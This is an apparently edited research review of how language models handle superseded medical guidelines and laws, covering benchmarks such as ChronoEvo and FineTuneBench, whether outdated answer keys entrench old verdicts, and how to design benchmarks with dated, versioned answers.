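ChronoEvo, released in October 2026, tests how a model performs when it doesn't have to remember anything. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, started from the guideline series that Guan and colleagues had assembled. They used GPT-5 to extract and verify 1,709 changed recommendations. The changes included new recommendations, different doses and different patient groups.

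In the main condition, each model received the earlier recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline and had to give a current recommendation. GPT-5 then assessed separately whether each response recognised the change, was clinically correct, and fully incorporated the new guidance, because a response can be correct but incomplete.

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
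|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest of the 14 models, but about one in 12 of its responses was clinically wrong even though it had access to the new guidance. The gap between recognising a change and fully incorporating it was 20 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and between 26 and 37 points for the 11 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

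A response can report that a guideline has changed and still leave out what the new edition recommends. Suppose a model reports that the CDC's 2022 opioid guideline no longer says three days of opioids will often be enough for acute pain, but then advises a doctor to prescribe whatever the patient asks for. The response omits the guideline's instruction to prescribe no more than is needed.

Most incomplete responses contained no outdated advice. Zeng and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B in detail and found that 41.5 percent of its responses did not fully incorporate the new advice. Only 5.9 percent of all its responses kept outdated content, and 4.5 percent mixed old and new advice. Together, these made up at most about a quarter of the incomplete responses. Other common faults included leaving out a critical condition, misstating the strength of a recommendation and applying it to the wrong patients.

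Some of these faults may have little to do with changes in the recommendations. Qwen3-4B was much less likely to incorporate a long recommendation fully than a short one, as we would expect of any model that has to reproduce a lot of detail. Running the same test on unchanged recommendations would show how many details the model drops anyway.

The type of change did affect how often outdated advice persisted. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 10.7 percent of cases where the guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, but in only 3.0 percent of cases where the guideline had added a new recommendation. This is a concern for questions about harm because revisions often keep the same treatment but change how strongly doctors should recommend it, or to whom.

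Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the updated evidence reduced the share of responses with outdated content from 5.9 to 4.3 percent and raised the share that was clinically correct from 80.2 to 82.6 percent. The share that fully incorporated the updated evidence barely changed, which again suggests that adherence to the old advice was not the main cause.

Two clinicians checked 300 of Qwen3-4B's responses without seeing GPT-5's judgements. They judged that 277 recognised the change and 156 fully incorporated it. Of the 144 that did not fully incorporate it, 61 were clinically wrong and 83 were acceptable. An incomplete response can therefore signal a clinical error, but counting them all as errors in a benchmark would exaggerate the danger.

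### Reading an overruling, and applying an unusual rule

In US law a change may appear only in a long judicial opinion. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, assembled 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. They gave each model the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words, and asked which case or cases that decision overruled, so the test measures how well models read an opinion rather than whether they remember the law.

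Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both mid-2025 models, named every overruled case in 73 and 71 percent of the pairs, respectively. When a decision overruled two precedents, models often named only one. They also named cases that the opinion merely mentioned, or that didn't appear in it.

The researchers then asked whether the later case had overruled the earlier one. The correct answer was always yes. GPT-5 said yes 75 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 42 percent, mostly because Gemini answered "unknown" to 131 of the 236 questions. When the researchers asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both models correctly said no every time. They could apply the rule that a court can't overrule a decision it hasn't yet made, but they were much less reliable at recognizing when a court had actually overruled one.

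GPT-5 did worse on older opinions. It identified the overruled cases in 82 percent of pairs from 1954 onwards, 54 percent of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35 percent of those from before 1882. The earliest period has only 17 pairs, so 35 percent means six correct answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute such declines to training data dominated by modern legal writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores varied much less, from 65 to 75 percent, so not all of these models do much worse on older opinions.

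In *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, Doyle and Tucker separated familiarity from reasoning in another way. US states sometimes have different rules for the same situation. The researchers asked models to apply a given rule to a simple set of facts. The rule was one most states follow, one few follow, or one the researchers had invented. They chose the facts so that each rule would change the outcome. The rules came from the law on damages, hearsay evidence and agreements not to compete with a former employer.

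The models did best with majority rules, worst with minority rules, and in between with invented ones. A rule's popularity should not affect the results if models reason only from the rule they are given. Doyle and Tucker suggest that a common rule can interfere with a rarer one that contradicts it.

This would be a problem for a state that has just changed its law, because a new rule can be rare at first. But interference alone doesn't explain why the models did better with invented rules than with real minority rules, since an invented rule also differs from the majority one. The researchers used only eight to 12 sets of facts for each area of law, so that ordering could be partly due to chance.

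### Do old answers reflect old values?

These studies test models' knowledge of guidelines and statutes and how well they apply them, so they don't show whether a model opposes assisted dying. If a model tells the patient in New York that her doctor must refuse, it may be repeating an old prohibition it learned from its training text, without having any settled tendency to judge assisted dying wrong. Its developer may also have trained it to avoid helping anyone to die, in which case it might give the same answer even if it had learned the new law.

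Supplying the current law helps to distinguish these explanations. When Prior and colleagues did this, GPT-5.1 reached roughly twice as many right outcomes, as we would expect if it had simply lacked the information. But few people have strong moral views about whether a tenant may object by email, so the German results don't show whether a model that accepts a correction about tenancy law would also accept one about assisted dying.

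None of these studies reports separate results for assisted dying, drug policy or data protection. The medical tests cover many subjects and may include a few relevant guidelines, such as those on opioids. The Supreme Court pairs probably include *Lawrence v. Texas* and the 2022 abortion ruling, since the court explicitly overruled earlier decisions in both. But Zhang and colleagues asked only which case had been overruled, so a correct answer doesn't show how a model weighs the interests involved.

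The tested models are much worse at recalling old guidelines than current ones, which also counts against the idea that models preserve the values or knowledge of the past. When GPT-5 ignored the year in a question, it sometimes gave today's recommendation as the one for 2000, which is the opposite of giving an outdated answer.

A better explanation may be that models tend to give whichever version of a rule they have seen most often, whatever date the question specifies. Soon after a change, most of the available text still describes the old rule. Years later, text describing the new rule is usually at least as common. This would fit both the lower accuracy on recent guidelines and the poor recall of replaced ones. However, OLMo 2 leaned towards newer verdicts despite having seen more of the older reviews, and none of these studies varied the amount of old and new text while keeping everything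 else the same, so this remains a hypothesis.

If the explanation is right, errors about New York's law should change direction over time. A model trained in late 2026 would be more likely to err by telling a dying patient that the prescription is still illegal, and one trained in 2036 by telling a lawyer that a prescription written in June 2026 was legal.

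## Does training or scoring against an old answer key entrench it?

Suppose a model tells the New York patient with five months to live that her doctor may not prescribe lethal medication. If it changes its answer as soon as someone shows it the 2026 statute, the answer was only outdated. Entrenchment makes an outdated answer harder to replace. We would see it if the model kept repeating the ban after reading the statute, while a similar model that had never learned the ban accepted the new law at once.

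An old answer key could help entrench outdated verdicts in four ways. Training can reward a model for giving the old verdict. Developers can release whichever version of a model best matches the old key. Text in which models repeat the old verdict can enter the training data of later models. Doctors, lawyers and officials can continue an old practice by following a model's outdated advice. The first two ways require a benchmark, but the last two could preserve any outdated answer, wherever the model learned it.

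### Rewarding the old verdict

In *Context Reasoner*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model directly on a legal answer key. They took PrivaCI-Bench's 6,348 labelled cases on the GDPR, HIPAA and the EU AI Act, set aside a fifth for testing and trained on the rest.

The team started with OpenThinker-7B, a small open model that already had extra training in maths, code and science. A much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote out its reasoning and a verdict for the training cases, and OpenThinker-7B learned to imitate the 5,080 responses that passed an automated check. That is about the number of training cases, although DeepSeek-R1 matched only 87 percent of the labels in the test set. The team may have asked DeepSeek-R1 again when its verdict didn't match the label, in which case some of the reasoning was written to fit the answer key.

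The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model answers questions, a program scores the answers, and the training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward for answer *a* to case *s* was

$$
R(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the verdict matches the label}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

Models received no credit for reasoning alone. If a label is out of date, a model that applies the amended law correctly scores 0, and one that reaches the old verdict through bad reasoning scores 1.

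| Model | GDPR | HIPAA | AI Act | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.1% | 76.7% | 47.2% | 70.7% |
| OpenThinker-7B, built from it | 87.3% | 81.4% | 70.5% | 79.7% |
| After imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 91.7% | 86.0% | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 92.2% | 88.4% | 84.3% | 88.3% |

Hu and colleagues report an improvement of 17.64 percentage points between the first and last rows. The earlier training in maths and science accounts for 9.06 of those points, the imitation stage for 7.65 and reinforcement learning for 0.93. Judging from the percentages, reinforcement learning added four correct verdicts out of about 1,270, only one of them under HIPAA. It raised the average scores of three other models and lowered those of another three. But reinforcement learning without the imitation stage raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the AI Act by 20 points, so the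 reward alone can change many verdicts.

Training on a key therefore moves a model towards that key. It is less clear whether the training makes the verdicts harder to change later. The final model also did better on two tasks in Chinese law and on LegalBench, a broad test of legal reasoning, where its score rose from 63.5 to 72.5 percent. This suggests that it learned something general about comparing facts with rules, which could help it apply a new rule. But the questions give only the name of the regulation and a description of the event, without a date or the legal text, so the model has to recall the rule from memory, where an old verdict could persist.

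To account for the AI Act's new ban on nude-image apps, Hu and colleagues would have to recheck their AI Act labels, add cases about the banned apps and replace their stored copy of the Act. They would also have to put the new text in DeepSeek-R1's prompt, because its training data predate the amendment. They could then repeat both training stages with the same reward formula and test the result against the corrected labels. All the experiments in their paper took about a month of GPU time and $100 of queries to DeepSeek-R1, so cost is unlikely to keep an old verdict in place. They report no test of the trained model on amended rules.

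An older experiment suggests that repeated training can tie an answer to a question's wording regardless of its date. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used the commercial services that let customers train OpenAI and Google models on their own examples. One question asked for the temperature at the start of a baseball game in September 2024, and the models learned the answer, 103 degrees. The researchers then changed the year in such questions to a future one, so the right response was to decline. The three OpenAI models declined only 4 to 10 percent of the time, though they had seen each question up to 30 times, more than most training would involve.

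### Choosing the version that scores best

A developer often trains several versions of a model and releases one. Huang and colleagues made eight updated versions of a model. Four were retrained, two retrieved documents, and two had their parameters edited to change particular pieces of knowledge. All eight scored lower than the original on an outdated lung cancer answer key and higher on the full SEER-Bench test of current cancer staging, although one gained only 0.3 points. A developer who chose among them using the old key alone would have kept the original, which had the lowest score on current staging.

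Few developers would rely on one test. The version trained on matching questions beat the original by 7.2 points on SEER-Bench and lost to it by 9.5 on the outdated key. If the developer averages the two scores and gives the outdated key a weight of *w*, the original wins when

$$
9.5w>7.2(1-w), \qquad \text{or } w>0.43
$$

More than half of the old key's answers were out of date, but it would change the decision only if it had nearly half the weight. A less outdated key would usually matter only when the candidates were otherwise very close.

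Huang and colleagues studied scores, not release decisions, so their results show how an old key could mislead a developer but not that it has done so. A developer that had kept the rejected versions could easily undo the effect by rescoring them against a corrected key.

### Old answers in new training text

A model's outdated claim that New York bans assisted dying might end up on a health website, and a later model might learn it from there. The evidence on stale answers tentatively suggests that models tend to give whichever version of a rule they have seen most often. If so, repeating the old rule online could delay the change to the new answer.

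Recycled model output could also speed up the change. Suppose 1,000 web pages state the old rule, and people publish 50 pages a month stating the new one. The new rule catches up in 20 months. Suppose models then add another 50 pages a month from the start. If 60 percent of those repeat the old rule, the new rule gains 70 pages a month and the old one gains 30, so the new rule catches up in 25 months. If only 40 percent repeat the old rule, it catches up in about 17 months. In this simple example, model-written text delays the change only if more than half of it repeats the old rule.

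*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of "model collapse", in which models get worse when developers train them on text that models produced. This evidence is about a general loss of quality, so it doesn't show whether recycled text has kept any particular outdated medical or legal answer in use. To find out, researchers would have to identify which pages in a training set came from models and check which version of a rule each page contains.

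### When professionals follow the model

Courts judge doctors by the standard of care, the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances. They treat what other doctors do as evidence of that standard, so if enough doctors followed an outdated AI model, their practice could make the old advice seem acceptable.

The best-known legal analysis suggests that, for now, liability pushes doctors towards accepted practice, whatever a model recommends. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen analysed eight scenarios and concluded that doctors would face liability only if they departed from the standard of care and the patient was injured as a result. The safest way to use AI was therefore to confirm what a doctor already planned to do. There was almost no case law on medical AI at the time, according to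 AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. Radiology Business reports that Price, Gerke and Cohen worried that doctors might reject AI recommendations that depart from the standard.

The effect on an old practice depends on whether the profession or the model has changed first.

| Accepted practice | Model's advice | Safer choice for the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old practice |
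| Old | New | Old practice |
| New | Old | New practice |

Because doctors can be sued for departing from accepted practice, the law helps preserve an old practice even when the model is current. It also gives doctors a reason to ignore a stale model once the profession has moved on.

This could change. In the analysis quoted by HealthExec, Price and his co-authors expect that doctors will be able to cite an AI recommendation to defend departing from the standard of care long before courts hold them liable for rejecting one. According to MedTech Dive, AI may eventually become part of that standard. An outdated model could then help set the standard that courts apply to the doctors who use it.

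Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau took this argument further in 2019, arguing that once AI systems clearly diagnose better than doctors, malpractice law will press doctors to use them. If most diagnoses in medical records then come from machines, later systems will learn from those records, and doctors may find the later systems' diagnoses hard to check. They proposed changing the liability rules so that doctors remain meaningfully involved.

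These arguments are all legal, and the available data come from a small study of opinions. Medical Economics (2025) describes focus groups with 18 surgeons from the United States and the European Union. The surgeons didn't regard AI as part of today's standard of care, though many expected it to become so. A study of entrenchment would need to compare how quickly doctors with and without an AI system change their practice after a guideline changes.

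A model's outdated answer could go uncorrected for longer when an official relies on it than when a lawyer does in a lawsuit. If a lawyer cites an overruled case, the opponent has a strong reason to find the later decision. But an official who wrongly refuses a licence because of the model's answer may hear no objection unless the applicant appeals.

### Feedback between models and beliefs

Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" for a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. In their mathematical model, one AI system and *N* − 1 users estimate the same unknown number. At each step, every user makes a new, imprecise measurement. The AI system combines the users' current beliefs and gives everyone the result. The users treat this result as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice.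 This makes them overconfident, and the AI system then learns from their overconfident beliefs.

Let λ₁ be the weight the AI system gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI system's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group settles on a false value if

$$
(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1
$$

With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the left side is 4, and the group locks in an error. With both weights at 0.05 it is 0.25, and the group finds the truth. Above the threshold, confidence based on repeated opinions grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so chance errors from the beginning outweigh later evidence. (As printed, the theorem says that each user's private average misses the true value, but an average of independent measurements always approaches it. The paper must mean the belief a user holds after consulting the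 AI system.)

Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but it depends heavily on how trust changes with group size. If the AI system simply averages its users' beliefs, λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1) and the left side becomes λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI system more than their own evidence. In the model, the unknown number also stays fixed, whereas laws change, and a single official text can replace any number of old opinions about what a statute requires. The model fits moral beliefs or clinical impressions better, because no such text exists for them.

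The researchers also ran simulations in which GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people began with differing views on four topics from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read everyone's views and issued a summary, and the people then updated their own. Another model placed each view on a scale from 0 to 1, and on all four topics the group ended up close to 0.1 or 0.9. The result recurred in eight runs, but one small model played every part, and the simulated people never received new evidence. Qiu and colleagues list the effect of new evidence as something to study next. This is the most important gap for the question of entrenchment, because a changed rule is new evidence.

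Their data from real users came from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 ChatGPT conversations from 167,000 users, recorded over a year. The researchers removed about 98,000 conversations, most of which came from software using the site as a free service. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If new versions trained on recent conversations narrow people's ideas, this variety should turn downward when the site switches versions. On the main measure, it did at all three switches they could study.

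Other results were mixed. Over the year, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-Turbo users. A separate analysis that tracked the most active individuals found declines on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and are not certain why the drops occurred. A person who mentions fewer concepts hasn't necessarily adopted a new belief, let alone an outdated one, so the WildChat data are weak evidence about whether people keep following superseded rules.

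### Teaching a model the new rule

Developers replace models often, which gives them regular chances to correct old answers. In the WildChat data, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo each went through three versions. A replacement helps only if its training includes the new rule and teaches the model to use it.

Huang and colleagues show that this is possible. They prompted a small model, Qwen3-4B, to judge whether each current cancer recommendation was correct. When it answered no, they had it give an alternative and describe how the two differed, then turned these contrasts into training questions. The most effective format had the model match several similar patients to recommendations from one shared list. Accuracy on SEER-Bench's 1,992 cases rose from 57.6 to 64.8 percent, and the share of responses with both a correct answer and correct reasoning rose from 50.7 to 59.6 percent. Accuracy also rose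 by 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another company.

Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose by 7.9 points on cases whose staging rules had changed in at least three successive revisions, and by 6.3 points on cases with fewer changes. If repeated changes left a model attached to old rules, we might expect less improvement on the rules that had changed most. Accuracy also rose from 56 to 62 percent on cases in which going back to an earlier rule would change the patient's stage, but there were only about 50 of these, so the gain represents three more correct answers.

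These results count against strong entrenchment, with some reservations. The model's rejected answers didn't have to come from an earlier guideline, so some of the improvement may have come from correcting ordinary mistakes. About 35 percent of the answers were still wrong after training. And the team studied cancer, where moral disagreement plays little part.

Some ways of updating the model made it worse at other tasks. On HealthBench Professional, a test based on real conversations with clinicians, training on the matching questions raised the original model's score from 0.247 to 0.263. The two retrieval methods lowered it to 0.177 and 0.195, and the two editing methods to 0.099 and 0.087. A developer who used one of these four methods to correct an outdated recommendation could therefore still have good reason to reject the updated model.

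FineTuneBench reports less encouraging results for updating models, although the models it tested date from 2024. Wu, Wu and Zou collected 125 real changes in medical guidance. For each model, they chose 50 questions it didn't already answer correctly, trained it on the new answers, and tested whether it could apply the same changes to short patient cases.

| Model | Repeats the new answer | Applies it to a patient |
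|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16% | 16% |

One change raised the age for routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, from 60 to 75 for adults without other illnesses. After training, GPT-4o gave the new age when asked for it directly. But when asked about a healthy 72-year-old woman, it recommended the vaccine because she was over 60.

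The same study suggests that much of the RSV error may come from GPT-4o learning to repeat a sentence without being able to use it, although the error looks like an old rule blocking a new one. GPT-4o also learned that an invented person weighed 189 pounds, then answered "No" when asked whether that person weighed more than 150. In that case, there was no older fact for the new one to displace.

Wu and colleagues found that models applied facts correctly 37 percent of the time on average when the facts were new, but only 19 percent of the time when they updated older ones. They suggest that updates are harder because the model has to displace what it has already learned. But the new facts came from news stories and descriptions of invented people, while the updated ones came from medicine and programming. To isolate the effect of an old answer, the researchers would have needed to compare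 questions of the same kind with and without an old answer.

### Changing the instructions

An organisation that uses a model can often change its answers without retraining it, by adding written principles to its instructions. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedConstBench*, call such a text a "constitution" and tested how much difference it makes. They gave ten open models 800 questions on medical ethics, half of them clinical dilemmas. Each model answered with no constitution and then with each of three:

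- the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics
- the World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health, which stresses patient autonomy and fair access
- a short safety instruction based on "first, do no harm"

The other nine models then scored each response from 0 to 2 on 12 criteria, three for each of the four principles of medical ethics that *PrinciplismQA* also uses. On a sample of 100 responses, the combined scores had a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, close to the 0.79 between human raters.

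The average score on the clinical dilemmas was 1.66 without a constitution and 1.73 with the WHO guidance. Most of the change was in the scores for autonomy and justice. One model, Yi-1.5-34B, went from 1.36 to 1.70 on justice. The guidance improved most models, but Llama-3-8B's overall score fell from 1.57 to 1.25. Yang and colleagues propose testing several constitutions on each model before choosing one. Testing on 30 dilemmas led to the same choice as testing on all 400 about nine times in ten.

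These scores measure how well a response covers the four principles, not its verdict on whether an act is permitted. A model could write more about autonomy and still tell the New York patient that her doctor must refuse. The WHO guidance also emphasises some of what the markers looked for, which would raise scores even if the model's judgement stayed the same. The German experiments described earlier, which gave models the right version of a statute, are better evidence that supplied text can change a verdict.

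A constitution can go out of date too. A hospital that put a superseded professional code in its instructions to AI models could keep getting the old answer from every new model it installed.

### Adding new legal periods

A model trained only on new material can lose what it learned before. That would be a problem for the lawyer who asks about a prescription written before New York's law took effect. Santosh and Vuong (2025), in *LexTempus*, tried to add recent law without overwriting the earlier material.

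They left the original model unchanged, attached a small module to it, and trained the module on court judgments in date order. When the model's predictions became unusually poor, suggesting that the language had changed, the system froze the existing module and added another, which started as a copy of the last. To answer a question, the system blended the modules, giving more weight to those trained on text similar to the question.

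Santosh and Vuong tested this on 15,729 judgments from the European Court of Human Rights and 29,856 from the EU's Court of Justice. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better.

| Method | Human rights judgments | EU judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary continued training | 3.22 | 5.28 |
| One added module | 2.53 | 4.72 |
| LexTempus | 2.46 | 4.65 |
| Retraining on a mix of new and old judgments | 2.45 | 4.63 |

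LexTempus nearly matched the best method while training less than 1 percent as many parameters. Mixing in old judgments helps a model retain them, but Santosh and Vuong warn, based on a case study, that it can also reinforce precedents that later decisions have superseded.

LexTempus may not avoid that problem either. It chooses modules by the similarity of the text, not by date, so a question about current law that resembles an old judgment could draw on the module trained on superseded cases. It adds a module when the language shifts, so it could miss an amendment that reverses a rule by changing one word. The experiments used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and measured the quality of its predictions and writing, but didn't test whether it gave the right verdict before and after a legal change.

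### An experiment that would decide the matter

None of these studies compares a model trained on an old key with an otherwise identical model that never saw it. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the old key made the new rule harder to learn or whether the new rule was hard to learn anyway.

A suitable experiment could start with about 30 invented rules, each in an old version and a new version that give opposite verdicts on the same facts. Because the rules are invented, the model can't have met either version before. The researchers would make three copies of one model and train them on the same cases for the same number of steps:

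- the old-key copy learns the old verdicts
- the new-key copy learns the new verdicts
- the control copy answers factual questions about the cases, such as who sent the information, and sees no verdicts

The researchers would then change the rules. The old-key copy and the control copy would have to learn the new version, and the new-key copy would have to go back to the old one. All three would receive evidence of the change in small, equal doses, with a test on unfamiliar cases after each dose. Let *n* be the number of training examples a copy needs before it gives the required verdict in 90 percent of those cases. The entrenchment ratio is

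$$
E=\frac{n_{\text{old key}}}{n_{\text{control}}}
$$

A ratio of 1 would mean the old key made no difference. The invented results below show why the new-key copy is also needed.

| Old-key copy | New-key copy, going back | Control copy | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 examples | 50 examples | 50 examples | No entrenchment |
| 200 examples | 200 examples | 50 examples | Any verdict becomes harder to replace once a model has learned it |
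| 200 examples | 50 examples | 50 examples | Something about the old versions makes them harder to replace |
| 20 examples | 20 examples | 50 examples | Learning one version makes the other easier to learn |

The last result is plausible, because a model already trained to apply a rule may only need to learn that the verdict has changed.

The researchers should repeat the test with passages placed in the prompt instead of training examples. A model might accept a new statute as soon as it appears in the prompt but need hundreds of training examples to give the new answer from memory. The researchers could also compare imitation alone with imitation followed by reinforcement learning to see whether rewarding the verdict has any further effect. They should retest each copy after some unrelated training, in case it drifts back to its first answer. A model's answers to cases under the same rule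 will tend to change together, so 30 rules with 20 cases each would be more informative than one rule with 600.

Invented rules would lack the old text that surrounds a real law and any moral weight the subject carries. A second round could use real amendments that took effect after the model's training data ended. Some could cover routine matters, such as whether a tenant can object by email, and others assisted dying. If the old-key copy needed far more evidence than the control to switch to the new rule on assisted dying, but not on tenancy, that would suggest the subject itself makes the old verdict harder to replace.

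## How can a benchmark be built so that it ages well?

An outdated answer key makes a benchmark's scores misleading, whether or not it also entrenches old answers. Developers can prevent much of the damage with little effort by recording each answer's source while they still have it in front of them. Dating the questions, rechecking the answers, rescoring old results and retiring the test take progressively more work, and each addresses a problem that the easier measures leave unsolved.

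### Recording where each answer came from

Several recent tests already record some of the information needed to find outdated answers. For *LEXam*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) collected 7,537 questions from law exams that the University of Zurich set between 2016 and 2023, and labelled each with the year of the exam and a jurisdiction (Swiss, international or generic). They acknowledge that later changes in the law may have made some answers outdated. They say the labels make the affected questions easy to identify, but they have only proposed a system for detecting and updating them.

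The labels would only narrow the search. If Switzerland amended one article of its tenancy law in 2027, every Swiss question in LEXam would predate the amendment, and a lawyer would have to read the tenancy questions to see which depended on that article. CPGBench, the test from *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, stores more detail. Each recommendation comes with its issuing body, date, country and level of evidence, so a developer could list every item from a particular 2016 American guideline.

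A benchmark can record when each rule was in force, since a publication date doesn't show when a newer rule replaced it. For *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026), law students recorded the start and end dates of provisions in three Chinese laws, across 13 versions from 2000 to 2025. Akarajaradwong and colleagues link every citation in the 1,670 items of NitiBench+ to the text in force on the day of the court's decision and to the current text. A program can then flag each difference between the two texts, so a lawyer only has to decide whether it affects the answer.

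### One item with three answers

The HIPAA rule on reproductive health records shows what a benchmark question's full record needs. The record below is for the earlier question of whether HIPAA lets a clinic hand over a woman's abortion records when a prosecutor in her home state subpoenas them.

| Field | Until December 2024 | December 2024 to June 2025 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Permitted | Prohibited | Permitted |
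| Source | HIPAA Privacy Rule, section 164.512(f) | Section 164.502(a)(5)(iii) | Section 164.512(f) |
| Version | Text before the 2024 rule | Text as amended in April 2024 | Text after the ruling in *Purl* |
| Valid from | 14 April 2003 | 23 December 2024 | 18 June 2025 |
| Valid to | 22 December 2024 | 17 June 2025 | Open |
| Jurisdiction | US federal law only | US federal law only | US federal law only |
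| Kind of question | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Review trigger | Compliance date of the 2024 rule | Ruling in a lawsuit against the rule | Appeal, or a new rule from the health department |

The middle column starts on the day clinics had to comply. A developer who entered the date the government issued the rule, or the date it formally took effect, would have marked correct answers wrong for months.

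The "kind of question" field separates this item from the question of whether the clinic *should* hand over the records, which would be an ethical item with its own record. The ethical item's source might be a panel of ethicists, and the judge's ruling in June 2025 would give them no reason to change their view. A clinical item's source would be an edition of a guideline.

The record yields two scores. Let *K*ᵢ(*d*) be the answer in item *i*'s record for date *d*. On day *T* a model answers *n* questions with no date, and *m* questions set on earlier dates. Its current score *C* and historical score *H* are

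$$
C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[a_i=K_i(T)], \qquad H=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[b_j=K_j(d_j)]
$$

where *a* and *b* are the model's answers, and each bracket counts as 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Suppose a developer asks three models about the subpoena on 10 July 2025, once without a date and once each for two earlier dates.

| Model | No date (permitted) | 10 November 2024 (permitted) | 10 March 2025 (prohibited) | Current score | Historical score |
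|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "permitted" | Right | Right | Wrong | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Always answers "prohibited" | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Follows the dates | Right | Right | Right | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

The model that always answers "permitted" has a perfect current score, although it may never have learned of the 2024 rule. It gets only the March question wrong, so a historical test needs dates on which the answer differed from today's.

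Some records also need the date on which the developer entered the answer. If court rulings apply retroactively, as Lord Goff argued, the valid-from date for the EU's 2025 decision on coded data is the start of the GDPR in 2018, but a developer couldn't have known that before the ruling. Recording both dates lets people tell a careless answer from one that only a later judgment made wrong.

A record can also include answers for future dates. For *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) collected 32,436 versions of French tax code articles, dated from 1938 to 2031. The Canadian item on assisted dying for mental illness could likewise include a provisional answer for 17 March 2027, which the developer would confirm or delete once Parliament had acted.

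### Dating a question or dropping it

Adding "on 10 March 2025" to the subpoena question takes almost no work and keeps the answer usable after the rule no longer applies. But a patient asking a model about her own situation will rarely mention the date. A test with only dated questions wouldn't show what the model tells her, so the developer also needs undated copies, and someone has to keep checking that their answers are still correct.

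A program can generate further questions from the same record. *LexKairos* (2026), which tests how well models handle dates in law, includes questions about when a version of a statute took effect, which version was in force on a given day, and whether a particular version was in force that day. If a model gets the subpoena question wrong for March 2025, questions like these would help show whether it had the rule's dates right.

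Some cases need the dates of both the act and the trial, because in many countries a defendant benefits if the legislature abolishes an offence between the two. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) includes 100 questions on this kind of problem in Korean law. Each summarizes a real judgment and describes a change in the law, then asks which combination of dates for the act and the trial could produce a similar result. Only eight of the questions concern amended statutes. The rest involve laws that the constitutional court struck down or precedents that judges changed. A law professor reviewed the questions, and the team left out disputed cases, so real disputes about dates are probably harder than these questions.

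Separate scores for old and new rules are worth publishing because an average can hide lopsided errors. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 answered 60 percent of the questions correctly when the judgment followed the new rule but only 5 percent when it followed the old one, an average of 33 percent. Guessing would have scored 25 percent. At the next setting, GPT-5 scored 75 percent under the new rule and 43 percent under the old one.

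GerLayQA, a collection of legal questions from members of the public in Germany, excludes questions if the legislature has since amended the relevant statutes. This kept the remaining answers valid, but it removed the cases that would test whether a model's answers reflect a change in the law. Under the same policy, a 2026 benchmark on assisted dying would have dropped its questions about New York, where the law had changed, and kept those about London.

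Developers can also invent changes in the law. For *LeKUBE* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024), annotators from Chinese law schools rewrote articles of the criminal and civil codes, for instance by altering a penalty, and wrote questions whose answers changed with them. A second annotator checked each one. The test also includes unamended articles, to see whether updating a model damages its existing knowledge. Nobody can have trained a model on these amendments before the test, and the developer knows exactly what changed. But a good score shows only that a method of updating a model works, and someone still has to check real answer keys against real law.

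### Setting review dates by field

Checking every item once a year would suit some but miss important changes to others. The intervals below are untested suggestions based on how quickly standards have changed in each field.

| Kind of item | Routine check | Reason to check sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Law on assisted dying, drugs or privacy | Every six months | A new law starts to apply, an exclusion expires, or a court rules |
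| Most clinical guidance | Every year | A new edition or a safety warning |
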